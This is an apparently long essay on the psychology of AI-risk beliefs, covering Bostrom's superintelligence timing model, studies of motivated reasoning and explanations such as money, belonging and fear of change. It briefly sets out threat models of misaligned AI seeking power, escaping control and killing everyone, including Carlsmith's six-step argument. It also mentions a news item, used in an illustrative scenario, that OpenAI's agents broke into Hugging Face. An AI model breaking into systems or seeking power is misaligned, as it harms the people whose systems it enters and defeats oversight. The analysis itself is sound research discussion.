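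Clark (2026) introduced the paper in his newsletter (*Import AI 445*) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Bostrom is more careful, saying that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also says he left out the interests of future generations, which he had planned to cover, because the paper was already too long. So the paper does not show that he has abandoned the 2003 argument.

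One objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Hardly anyone would agree to a launch that was certain to kill 97% of us and give everyone else 1,400 years. Yet it would pass his test, because 3% of 1,400 is 42 years, two more than the average person has left. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the rationalist forum LessWrong, a commenter made the related point that ordinary people want things the calculation omits, such as happy lives for their children or for the world not to end. Someone replied that this was true, and that concern for one's children is a reason to wait but concern for one's parents is a reason to hurry.

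These objections are good reasons not to base policy on the model. But the model does show that hope for a transformed future can support either caution or haste, depending on whose future a person has in mind. Someone thinking of trillions of possible descendants should be willing to wait a very long time, while someone who hopes to be there in person can't wait that long. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) reached a similar result and found it worrying that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take more risk with superintelligence than would be wise for humanity as a whole.

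### People who do not want to be killed

Most people who worry about AI have probably never thought about the Virgo Supercluster. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people commonly want a rogue superintelligence not to kill them, their families or their friends. They offer no survey to support this, but it is hard to doubt.

Some well-informed people also talk about the danger in this personal way. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58, discusses his prospects of reaching 65 rather than dying before then in an AI apocalypse. If he has twenty-five years left, Bostrom's simplest formula implies that he should accept a risk of up to 98% for the chance of another 1,400 years. But he calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent, including Bostrom's paper. Perhaps he doubts that he could gain the 1,400 years, or perhaps he minds what would happen to everyone else. Either way, a person can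 fear for his own life without drawing the conclusion that follows from a model of self-interest.

Coxon seems to have been moved by fear when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 in protest at what he saw as its irresponsible approach to building superintelligence. The Irish Times quotes him as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and reports that he put the probability at about 10%. That concern doesn't depend on hope for a glorious future. Giving up a job at a leading AI company is also better evidence of sincerity than a speech. But it doesn't show whether he wanted to prevent a catastrophe or secure a transformed future, because someone who valued the far future above everything else would have had just as good a reason to resign.

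His estimate does show that a worried person now has little need for arguments about distant galaxies. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from all other causes in thirteen years. Vast numbers of future people matter most to the argument when the probability is tiny or the danger is centuries away. Coxon gave a fairly large probability within a few years, and for someone who accepts it, the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

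Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's assessment, according to the same column. He is also one of the most hopeful writers on AI. When Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cures every disease and makes the old young again, he points readers to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace: How AI Could Transform the World for the Better*. In that essay, Amodei says that one of his main reasons for concentrating on the risks is that they are all that stands between us and a fundamentally positive future. By his own account, he worries about AI largely because of what he hopes for from it. Häggström counts a paper by Amodei, along with Bostrom's, as an argument for accelerationism. Some readers could therefore see Amodei as predicting catastrophe, and others as promoting a utopia.

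### Frightening or inspiring other people

A related question, of practical interest to advocates, is whether fear or hope persuades audiences better. Severin Field's small experiment offers little evidence that fear is especially persuasive, since even a vivid warning had much the same effect as an ordinary magazine article. But none of its texts was designed to inspire hope, so it could not compare the two emotions.

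Public health researchers have spent longer studying whether to appeal to hope or fear. A 2012 meta-analysis found that messages about what people stand to gain are better at encouraging habits such as exercising or quitting smoking than messages about what they stand to lose. Applying this finding to AI would be rash, because smokers can protect themselves by quitting and will feel some of the benefit within weeks, whereas people who read about superintelligence can do very little about it alone.

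Even larger and better experiments on messages about AI wouldn't show what moves the people who already believe in the danger. These experiments measure what strangers think a few minutes after reading a short text, whereas Coxon and Yudkowsky reached their views over years, through work and argument. What persuades a listener may also differ from what motivates the speaker. A doctor may find that her patients quit smoking when she mentions their grandchildren, even though she went into medicine because she loved anatomy.

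### If the good future were merely ordinary

A thought experiment helps clarify what the concerned are aiming for. Suppose they learned that superintelligence would bring nothing special even if all went well. People would still live to about eighty, catch colds and pay rent, and nobody would ever settle another star system. Would the concerned still think the danger deserved serious effort?

A mother who fears for her children would probably become more opposed to building superintelligence if she stopped believing in a wonderful future, since nothing would offset the risk. The bottom row of the table above supports her view. If we count only people alive now, and life after a launch is no longer and no better than life today, the highest acceptable risk is zero because they have nothing to gain from the gamble.

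Someone who had relied on *Astronomical Waste* would lose much more. Without the 10³⁸ lives a century, the paper's argument that reducing existential risk should come before everything else would fail. Even so, an ordinary future could be long. If Earth supported ten billion people at a time for another million years, and each lived about eighty years, there would be 125 trillion more lives. Someone who cares about future people in general, and not only about immortal or spacefaring ones, would still have a very strong reason to prevent extinction.

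Yudkowsky and Soares pass the test by their own account. They write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", and that they care both whether people alive today are killed and what happens later. Yudkowsky might well have failed the test in 2000. He had thought it possible that superintelligences would be right to destroy us, and he later recalled that the future had mattered more to him than his own life. Coxon's quoted words suggest that he would pass, but there are too few of them to be sure. Amodei's case is harder to judge, because he gives the good future as a main reason for his concern but does not say that it is the only one.

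One weakness of such testimony is that few people would admit in public, or perhaps even to themselves, that the deaths of eight billion people troubled them mainly because humanity would never settle other galaxies. We also can't learn much from what the concerned do now, because people with either motive have reason to slow down a technology they think is likely to kill everyone.

Someone who only wanted her family to be safe could accept a permanent ban on superintelligence if it worked, whereas someone who hoped for a transformed future would want the ban to end one day. As Bostrom notes, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Bostrom's own list of the dangers of a pause includes the possibility that it could become a lasting ban and the promise of superintelligence would never be realized.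 All three still want the future that drew them to the subject, though Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to accept that everyone now alive, including themselves, may die of old age before it comes.

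## How does motivated reasoning work, and how strong is it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky says he once wanted superintelligence so much that he flinched from the thought of extinction. If he remembers correctly, that was motivated reasoning. We can easily suspect the same of almost anyone we disagree with, so it helps to have evidence from controlled studies. Psychologists do find motivated reasoning in these studies, but they disagree about how common it is and how much of what looks like it has another cause.

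### How a wish can change a belief

Much of the research builds on *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Kunda distinguished the motive to reach an accurate conclusion from the motive to reach a particular one, which she called directional. *Motivated Reasoning as Bias*, an essay on a rationalist forum, compares a directional motive to badly calibrated scales, because it distorts judgment the same way every time. For example, a man's hope that a woman likes him will bias how he reads every message she sends.

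Most people also want to be right, which limits how far their wishes can change their beliefs. A novelist who wants to be rich can't decide that she is, because she can see her bank balance. But if she wants her new book to be good, she has more freedom to believe that it is. She can show it to the friend who loved the last one, decide that the agent who turned it down never got past page ten, and remember the one kind sentence in a long letter of criticism. Her wish has affected which evidence she looked for, how harshly she judged it and what she remembered, without her ever lying to herself. Each step probably seemed reasonable when she took it.

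In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd tries to explain why people don't notice their own motivated reasoning. Herd studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before he moved to AI alignment. He thinks the brain learns which thoughts to pursue much as it learns which actions to take, through reward. Being right is usually rewarding, but so is reaching an answer that we like or that our friends share, and the brain mixes these rewards. A thought that might end in admitting a mistake feels slightly unpleasant from the start, so our attention goes elsewhere. He says this happened with the essay itself, which he put off because he feared writing it badly and turning readers against the subject.

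A wish can also affect when we stop thinking. Someone who stops whenever he reaches a conclusion he likes may reason correctly at every step and still end up believing what he wanted to.

### What the experiments measured

The largest of these effects is on what people choose to read. In a typical experiment, researchers ask participants for their opinion on an issue, show them a list of article titles from both sides, and let them choose which to read. Hart and colleagues combined many such studies in 2009, and Herd gives their average result as an odds ratio of 1.92. With a balanced list, people would choose nearly two articles they expected to agree with for every one they expected to disagree with.

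Effects on how people judge evidence tend to be smaller. Herd estimates that people usually rate evidence 8 to 16% higher when it suits them, for example 4 instead of 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The range is rough because he based it on a meta-analysis of political bias and a handful of the studies in it.

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found a much larger effect in 2006, when they asked people to rate political arguments. They told participants to set their feelings aside and be objective, gave them more time than usual, and afterwards asked them to write down every thought they had had. Herd reports that bias reached 30 to 40% among participants with strong opinions and more knowledge of the subject. These people spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to attack them. They listed at least six hostile thoughts about an unwelcome argument,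 but on average only about half a thought that strengthened the other side's case.

Some studies find that people remember arguments they agree with about 10% better than arguments they disagree with, while others find no difference or the reverse. Herd suspects that we sometimes remember the most irritating arguments against our views instead of the best ones, which would make our opponents seem more foolish than they are.

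These results don't yet show that wishes are responsible, because people favour what they already believe even when they have nothing to gain from it. Psychologists call this tendency confirmation bias, and motivated reasoning is only one of its causes. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards and have to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other". They should turn over the card that shows an even number, since a vowel on its back would break the rule. In a meta-analysis of 228 experiments, only about a quarter of participants did so, although hardly anyone can have cared whether the rule was true.

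In a 2002 study, Dawson and colleagues asked some participants to test a claim implying that they might die early, and others to test a negative stereotype about themselves. According to Herd, about 50% of people testing an unwelcome claim looked properly for evidence against it, compared with about 15% of the rest. Many of them could evidently reason well enough to solve the puzzle, but they were much more likely to do so when they wanted the claim to be false. A clever person could apply the same skill to every argument that AI will kill us, or to every argument that it won't, and never notice how much less carefully he checks arguments for the other side.

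Two of the most alarming findings in this field have not held up. The backfire effect, in which evidence against a belief makes people hold it more firmly, now seems to have been real but rare. The original finding concerned weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and Wood and Porter reported in 2019 that the effect did not appear even in fairly similar cases. The second finding is Dan Kahan's "motivated numeracy", in which people who are good with numbers are more biased about politically charged data, supposedly because they use their skill to defend their side. Herd says this did not replicate either, although he adds that intelligence and expertise don't usually reduce bias.

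Some research is more encouraging. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after they had seen new evidence with those of an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the ideal. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, found that people learn political facts as "cautious Bayesians", who change their minds in the direction the evidence supports but less than an ideal Bayesian would.

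### What selective reading can do

Even a modest bias can have a large effect if it influences many small choices. Suppose that Priya and Tom both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. Priya has just told her friends that she is leaving her law firm to campaign against AI, while Tom has just accepted a job at an AI company. Half the items of evidence available to them suggest danger and half suggest safety. Each item has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so an item suggesting danger should multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.5, and an item suggesting safety should divide them by 1.5.

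Each of them reads ten items, chosen at odds of 1.92 to 1 in favour of the side they prefer. Priya will read on average about 6.6 items that suggest danger and 3.4 that suggest safety, a surplus of about 3.2. Since 1.5 to the power of 3.2 is roughly 3.6, her odds of catastrophe rise from 1 to 9, or 0.11, to about 0.40, which is a probability of 29%. Tom's odds fall by the same factor, leaving him at 3%. If they had read everything, they would both still be at 10%.

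| What they do | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the evidence | 10% | 10% |
| Read ten items of their own choosing | 29% | 3% |
| Read thirty items of their own choosing | 84% | 0.2% |
| Read ten, and misjudge each one slightly | 44% | 1.6% |

In the bottom row, Priya and Tom are assumed to treat each congenial item as having a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and each uncongenial one a ratio of 1.4. This difference of about 14% is similar to the bias people show when they rate evidence in experiments. The third row may be more worrying, because there hard work makes the problem worse. After thirty items, Priya and Tom would both feel well informed, and each would think the other had lost touch with reality.

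Priya could avoid this by accounting for how she chose her articles. If she picked most of them because their titles sounded alarming, she can't infer how dangerous AI is from how many of them are alarming. The example is also exaggerated, since thirty articles about AI are likely to repeat a few arguments, and she should not keep changing her odds each time an argument is repeated. Unlike Priya, specialists have usually come across all the main arguments already, but as Herd notes, they still have to choose which ones to take seriously and think about at length.

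### The same behaviour without a wish

Suppose Priya and Tom, having done their reading, both hear that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Priya sees an early sign of machines escaping control, while Tom sees a security bug that engineers will fix. Their disagreement doesn't prove that either is guilty of wishful or fearful thinking, because people who honestly started from different opinions would also react differently. Similarly, a cook whose thermometer reads 80 degrees in boiling water can conclude without bias that it is broken, because she already knows that water boils at about 100 degrees.

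Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, showed that this problem goes deeper than it seems. A simple model in the same spirit shows how the result works. An unbiased person multiplies her prior odds, which express what she thought beforehand, by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. A motivated person also multiplies by a number *w*, which stands for the strength of her wish:

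odds afterwards = prior odds × likelihood ratio × *w*

Suppose that what a person knows supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that her wish triples the odds. She will say 25%, and if she then sees evidence that doubles the odds, she will say 40%. An unbiased person who started at 25% would also say 40%, and the two would continue to agree whatever further evidence they both saw. Because *w* and the prior odds are multiplied together, nobody can tell from her answers how much of her opinion comes from each.

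In Little's model, everyone with a directional motive has such a double, which he calls a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent". He assumes one natural way of representing motives, so the result doesn't cover every way a wish might affect beliefs. Where it does apply, comparing how two camps respond to the same news can't show whether either is engaging in motivated reasoning, because an unbiased explanation always exists but may not be the true one. Little developed the argument further in a 2025 article on how to distinguish motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating.

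Herd accepts the proof but doubts that it shows such people are rational. The Bayesian explanation may need the two sides to start from very different priors, and he asks whether we should call a process fully rational if two equally intelligent people end up disagreeing because of which friends and arguments they met first. Nadia, the invented engineer, may have updated perfectly on everything she heard in her reading group, but she would still have joined the group by luck.

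### Experiments that can tell the difference

The obvious remedy is to assign the motive at random, so that people with and without it start out with similar beliefs on average. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree a convincing test must manipulate the motive itself, though he thinks nobody has yet done so cleanly. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski came fairly close in 2026. They gave people a personality test and falsely told them that their personality matched the character of a randomly assigned nation, such as France, which gave them something like a team. Herd reports small but statistically clear effects on how these people judged misinformation, even though few can have cared much about their new team.

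Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, told one group a fact that bore on a political belief and asked what they now believed. They asked another group what they would believe if the same fact were true. People who were told the fact changed their beliefs less than the other group said they would, especially when the fact was unfavourable to their side. Lilley and Wheaton take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, since people have little reason to resist a hypothetical. But people may also overestimate how readily they would change their minds, which could produce the same result.

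A third design depends on the order in which people learn things. An unbiased reasoner who receives two pieces of information should end up with the same belief whichever comes first. Someone who learns which conclusion she wants before she sees the other information can ignore whatever doesn't fit, but she can't if she has already taken it in. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used this idea in two experiments about real American ballot propositions.

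In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans saw which party's politicians supported each proposition and read a reason for or against it. The endorsements influenced how people said they would vote more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. But the order in which people saw the endorsement and the reason made no difference, so they may have followed their party simply because they trusted its judgment.

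In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the parties and randomly assigned each participant a side to argue. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for a proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side beforehand seems to have changed how they took in the same facts.

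Little and Nunnari suggest, more speculatively, that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. If so, we should expect a good deal of it in the public debate about AI, where writers, campaigners and executives have usually taken a side before they read a new study. Some members of the public may be more open-minded about superintelligence because nobody has asked them to defend a position on it.

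### Do people believe good news because it is good?

A popular explanation for why people dismiss AI risk is that extinction is too horrible to think about. The economist Michael Thaler has tested the underlying idea that people believe what makes them feel better.

His method, introduced in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), gives people a message that would teach an unbiased reasoner nothing about its source. One question asks what percentage of children with a certain kind of leukaemia survive for at least five years. A participant gives the number she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then tells her that the true answer is greater than her guess, or that it is less. The message comes from a randomly chosen source, either one that always tells the truth or one that always lies. Since she thought "greater" and "less" equally likely, neither message should make her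 trust the source more. If people trust the source more when it says "greater", which here means that more children live, they must be favouring good news.

Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, collected 5,692 such judgments from 1,521 people on topics that included infant mortality, poverty, war and other people's happiness. On average, people thought good news was 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, so they showed no sign of favouring good news. But they thought news was 5.3 points more likely to be true when it favoured their political party, and 8.5 points more likely when it said they had done better than expected on the earlier questions. The method can therefore detect motivated reasoning, and the estimate for good news is precise enough to rule out an effect a third as large as those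 for politics and self-image.

The average result also doesn't seem to come from optimists and pessimists cancelling each other out. People whose first guesses were too gloomy were no more likely to trust bad news than people whose guesses were too cheerful. This is slight evidence against Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that disposition explains who worries about technology, although judging a message about infant mortality is very different from forecasting what AI will do.

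The results weaken the claim that people reject the idea of doom simply because it is unpleasant. In a follow-up survey, 69% of respondents expected good news of this kind to make people happier, so the participants probably did care about the outcomes. But this did not distort their judgment the way caring about their party or their own ability did. If the same is true of AI, people's jobs or political identities may affect their views of the risk more than their horror of extinction does. Yudkowsky's flinch fits this pattern, because he had already decided to spend his life bringing superintelligence about.

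But Thaler asked only about the welfare of other people, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the person judging the evidence. Dawson's participants reasoned differently when a claim concerned their own early death. An experiment about AI would have to ask people about their own survival without involving their politics or self-image, which would be hard now that so many people have taken sides.

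### Why AI leaves so much room for bias

Herd thinks that questions about AI risk are unusually vulnerable to these biases. He cites a 2009 paper in which Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had begun from opposing views of expert intuition, agreed on when it deserves trust. The field must have stable patterns, and experts must have had enough practice at recognizing them, with quick and clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters work under such conditions, but people who make long-range political forecasts do not. People who think about AI do get some feedback, for instance when a new system passes a test they expected it to fail, but nobody can practise on existential catastrophes.

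The subject also requires many judgment calls. For example, Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. To update a forecast properly on this news, a person would have to estimate how much more likely a company is to write such a document in a world where AI goes well than in one where it goes badly. Any estimate is close to a guess, so someone who prefers a particular answer can easily settle on it.

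The choice of questions may matter even more. Herd compares two analyses from 2022 by careful writers who reached very different conclusions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six steps: people develop advanced AI, they give it dangerous amounts of power, its goals are misaligned, nobody corrects this, it seeks power, and the result is an existential catastrophe. The argument is conjunctive, meaning that all six must happen, so Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for them. He got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%.

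Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, assumes instead that we build AGI soon and asks what would have to go right. The state of the world must allow people to use AI well, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organizations involved must be run well enough to act on the solution. His argument for doom is disjunctive, because failure on any one of these is enough to cause catastrophe. He puts the chance of catastrophe above 90%.

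A person with no opinion could get both results. If she answers "fifty-fifty" to every question on Carlsmith's list, the chance of catastrophe is six halves multiplied together, or 1.6%. If she does the same on Soares's list, the chance that everything goes right is one in eight, so the chance of catastrophe is 87.5%. Part of the gap comes from Soares's assumption that AGI is coming, but if she also assumes this for Carlsmith's list, five steps remain and the chance of catastrophe is still only about 3%.

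Logically, either list could be rewritten in the form of the other, and someone with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from both. But people who are unsure tend to give middling answers, and when an outcome requires every condition on a list to be true, a string of middling answers makes it look unlikely. Herd says he can make the two approaches agree with his own estimate, but only with some effort. Both authors may have had no motive for their choices, and experts can try each other's lists. The danger is greater for a newcomer, who may see one list first and take its answer as her starting point. If she likes that answer, she will have less reason to look for the other list.

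Herd also estimates how far these biases might mislead someone in total. He assigns a factor to each of four stages: framing the question, selecting evidence, judging it and remembering it. He then counts each stage again, because the people whose opinions we trust have biases of their own, and multiplies the eight factors together. He shrinks the result somewhat, since the biases will not always push in the same direction. The table gives his results for a belief that deserves a probability of 50%.

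| Type of thinker | Probability after bias |
|---|---|
| Very careful about bias | 58% |
| Average scientist | 69% |
| Average participant in a study | 86% |
| Motivated and in an echo chamber | 97% |

These figures are guesses, as Herd says repeatedly. He found no usable data on framing, and for the social factors he mostly assumed that other people's biases matter about as much as our own. Without the framing and social factors, the study participant's 86% would be about 66%. Herd also treats the ratio of 1.92 from the reading experiments as a measure of how far people's odds move, but how far they move depends on how much people read and how strong the evidence is. In the example of Priya and Tom, the same ratio changed the odds by a factor of 3.6 after ten items, but would change them by a factor of only about 1.14 after one. His total could therefore be much too high or much too low.

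Herd's calculation also leaves out the double-counting of other people's opinions, which he thinks may be a severe problem. If the same book worried all ten members of a reading group, and each then became more confident because the other nine were worried, they would feel sure of something for which they had only one source. The same could happen in an office where everyone is relaxed about AI. The factor in his calculation that raises 50% to 86% for someone who leans towards doom would lower it to about 13% for someone who leans the other way.

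## What besides evidence could lead people to expect catastrophe?

Seth Herd's calculation starts with a person who already leans one way. Someone with shares in an AI company has an obvious reason to lean towards thinking AI is safe. It is harder to see why anyone would want to believe that AI will kill everyone, but that belief can bring a person a salary, a circle of friends or a reason to get up in the morning. In other proposed explanations, which don't involve a wish, people dread any strange future or have fitted AI into a very old story about the end of the world.

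### Money, attention and influence

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter The Batch, AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng lists ways people can benefit from raising alarm about AI. He says companies that train large models can use fear to persuade governments to burden their competitors, including those who release their models for anyone to use. Entrepreneurs can impress investors with the idea that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Alarm is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets a company or a legislator pose as the saviour. Safety laws create business for anyone who helps AI developers comply with them, and Ng says that a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, had such a conflict of interest.

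A company could pursue most of these rewards without anyone there believing in the danger. But Ng also describes how people might come to believe in it. He has seen people make mild statements about AI's dangers, receive some praise or attention, and become more alarmist over time. He thinks they then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. A professor who told an audience in 2023 that AI might kill us all would find it awkward to say in 2026 that she had been wrong.

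Ng gives no data and doesn't say whom he has watched. He also admits that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, which is why he usually argues about policies on their merits.

If money explains the concern, people should have become concerned when there was money in it. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they and others were giving warnings years before today's AI companies existed. They say they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. We have only their word for that conversation, but publication dates support the general point. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, for instance, appeared twelve years before OpenAI did.

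Altman's record fits poorly with the theory that talk of extinction is a sales technique. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But when he addressed Congress in 2023, according to If Anyone Builds It, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity and left this one out. If he had hoped to frighten legislators into regulating his rivals, he would have had no better opportunity. He may have judged that smaller dangers would sound more respectable, and so still have been thinking of his company's interests, but that would mean talk of extinction isn't always good for business.

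Some people warned of catastrophe before there was corporate money in it, so that money can't be what first convinced them. Other motives may have influenced them, since a small nonprofit also needs its donors to stay worried, and an obscure writer may crave attention more than a famous one. We also can't infer much from the early warnings about people who joined later. Someone who takes up AI safety today can hope for a career in it, as the fictional engineer Nadia did. But the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey got no publicity or funding for their individual answers, and about half of them still put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more.

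Philip Ball, who wrote the Prospect essay, suspects a subtler reward. He thinks Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations the rest of us can't understand. On this view, the danger of AI shows the genius of its makers, who now seem to believe the myth themselves. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments how journalists decide who counts as an expert on AI. They listen credulously to people from the industry, whether those people promise wonders or disaster, but ignore the critics or bring them on as token sceptics.

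Flattery is a plausible source of bias, but it does little to explain why someone would expect catastrophe from AI rather than benefits. Participants in Michael Thaler's experiments favoured messages that said they had done well, and engineers may likewise favour the belief that their inventions are powerful. But an engineer could be just as proud of a machine that cured cancer and obeyed him, so flattery would explain Andreessen's expectations about as well as Hubinger's. It also fits badly with LeCun, who dismisses the danger even though he has as much right as almost anyone to feel proud of modern AI.

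### Belonging and a sense of mission

Some of the most detailed accounts of fear as a habit come from people who have had the habit. In 2012, Valentine, who writes under that name on LessWrong, helped found CFAR, which ran workshops on clear thinking. By then he had been trying to save the world for about ten years. He left CFAR in 2018 and realized two years later that he had been using fear of the world's end "like an addictive drug".

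In a 2022 post, Valentine described how people can become addicted to thinking about the end of the world. In his account, they have some old pain that they can't bear to feel. Thinking hard about catastrophe drowns out the pain but doesn't address its cause, so they have to keep going back. Their alarm then spreads to other people. Thinking about catastrophe can also be exciting. When Valentine was most absorbed in the danger, even how to deal with the rubbish at a workshop seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. At other times he collapsed into despair.

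Valentine said that he was not denying the risk and that the arguments for it might be perfectly correct. But he proposed a rule for detecting the habit: if your body is in a state of emergency, and nothing you do in the next few minutes will affect whether you survive, you are not seeing your situation accurately. One reader objected by describing a man locked in a room without water, behind a door with a five-digit combination lock. At one attempt a second, he would need nearly 28 hours to try every code, so no particular minute matters much, yet he really is in danger. Another reader answered that a pounding heart would not help him try the codes. Both readers seem right, and their points together show that a person's panic is poor evidence of the size of the threat.

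Other readers recognized themselves or their friends in the post. One described people competing to show how clever they were by being more worried than everyone else. But several said they had never felt anything like what Valentine described and still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. One of them disliked stories about saving the world and would much rather have been exploring new frontiers.

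The most informative replies came from people who said the description had once fitted them, but that they had since calmed down and still thought AI might kill everyone. If dread had been sustaining their belief, the belief should have weakened as the dread faded. This is weak evidence, because only a few people reported it, and anyone who had lost both the fear and the belief would have had little reason to be reading the forum.

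The feeling of mission may also result from the belief. Another longtime rationalist, who had talked with a few hundred people as they came to take superintelligence seriously, thought the process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some began to agonize over whether they could still justify buying hot cocoa. People who conclude that the world is in danger will naturally look for others who agree, and will feel that their work is important. Doctors in an epidemic do the same, and nobody thinks they believe in the virus because they want company.

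The desire to belong explains why worry about catastrophe is so common in certain circles better than it explains why anyone outside them agrees. Geoffrey Hinton had a long and famous career before he took up the subject in public, and he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers more freely. A need to belong probably wasn't what persuaded him.

### Fear of change

The economist Robin Hanson, who has spent four decades among futurists and their audiences, thinks the fear of AI is largely a fear of the future. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he observes that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future but become deeply uncomfortable when someone describes a distant one in plausible detail. Usually they can reassure themselves that it is all science fiction. ChatGPT made this harder by giving them a glimpse of a world in which machines like it fill many important roles.

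Hanson supports this diagnosis by arguing that our future was never going to be "aligned" anyway. Human cultures are very malleable. Over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. At fifty times today's rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. Our descendants would soon have values we found alien, and they would be more powerful than us within our lifetimes.

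Hanson then compares this future with the one his Twitter followers feared most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers everything and kills us all. He sees three main differences. The AI would be made of metal and mathematics, it would change much faster (implausibly fast, in his view), and a single conqueror would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. Most of the readers he asked said they were far more worried about AI because human descendants would presumably share more of our values. He complained that they couldn't really explain why.

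One of those readers pointed out that in the AI scenario everyone also dies, which seems a large difference. Descendants who hated our music and thought our morals were wrong would still need air and food, and most would probably be fond of their grandparents. Hanson asks how sure we are that they wouldn't kill us, and nobody can be certain. But if his argument makes our descendants look more dangerous than we thought, it gives us no reason to think AI is less dangerous than we thought.

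Hanson's diagnosis also implies that people who fear AI should tend to fear other big changes. He says the public effectively voted against nuclear energy fifty years ago, after seeing that future unusually vividly, and more recently against human genetic engineering. But Yudkowsky and Soares are enthusiastic about both technologies. Another of Hanson's readers said that he and his friends welcome new technology in general but think superhuman AI could end the human race the way humans have wiped out less intelligent species.

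The podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, calls himself a techno-optimist in the short term. He gives "foom", the sudden self-improvement that Hanson's followers feared, only a 10% probability, so at least four-fifths of his 50% p(doom) must come from other scenarios. Hanson may be right about much of the public, although he offers little evidence beyond his own experience. He seems wrong about many of the people who have argued longest that AI is dangerous, since they grew up longing for the kind of future he says people can't face.

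### An old story about the end of the world

Many people have noticed that talk of superintelligence sounds religious. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares it with the apocalypses of the early Christians, who expected God to overthrow their oppressors, create a perfect world and raise the righteous in glorious new bodies. He finds similar promises in writing about AI, with technology or evolution in place of God.

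The anthropologist Beth Singler looked for this pattern among people who discuss AI. At a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain, she heard a speaker urge the audience of about sixty to work on ending suffering by redesigning human nature. She suggested to members of the society that their search for one ultimate rule of ethics sounded rather like talk about God, which they strongly denied. Her example of despair was a 2010 thought experiment from LessWrong, in which a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew that it might exist and did not help to build it. Some LessWrong members said they had heard similar ideas in Sunday school. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying it had caused some readers psychological damage.

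The thought experiment resembles the threat of hell. But it is a strange example of concern about AI, because its superintelligence is supposed to work for human flourishing, and Yudkowsky hoped that the reasoning was wrong. The usual argument for danger involves no judgment of sinners, since a misaligned AI would kill everyone for the same reason, whether they had supported it, opposed it or never heard of it. The religious comparison fits Yudkowsky's hope in 2000 for "the true Utopia" much better than it fits *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

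Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* makes a similar distinction. Christian movements that expected the end of the world looked forward to a permanent utopia brought about by Christ. The fear that technology will destroy civilization is different and, in this account, surprisingly recent. The industrial revolution didn't produce it. Some nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that industry would collapse when coal ran out, but the public took little notice. Then the First World War convinced almost every commentator in the West that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilization, and this fear helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. Later fears concerned nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* concludes that the demand for such apocalypses far exceeds the supply, since civilization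 is still here.

The list is a fair challenge and should sober anyone who is sure of doom, but it is weaker evidence against moderate estimates. If each of those last four dangers had carried a 10% chance of destroying civilization, there would still have been a 66% chance of surviving all four. We also couldn't have observed the opposite result, because a civilization that had destroyed itself would not be around to review its predictions. And some of the fears may not have come true partly because people were frightened enough to act. Palladium grants that we should judge each prediction by its own reasoning.

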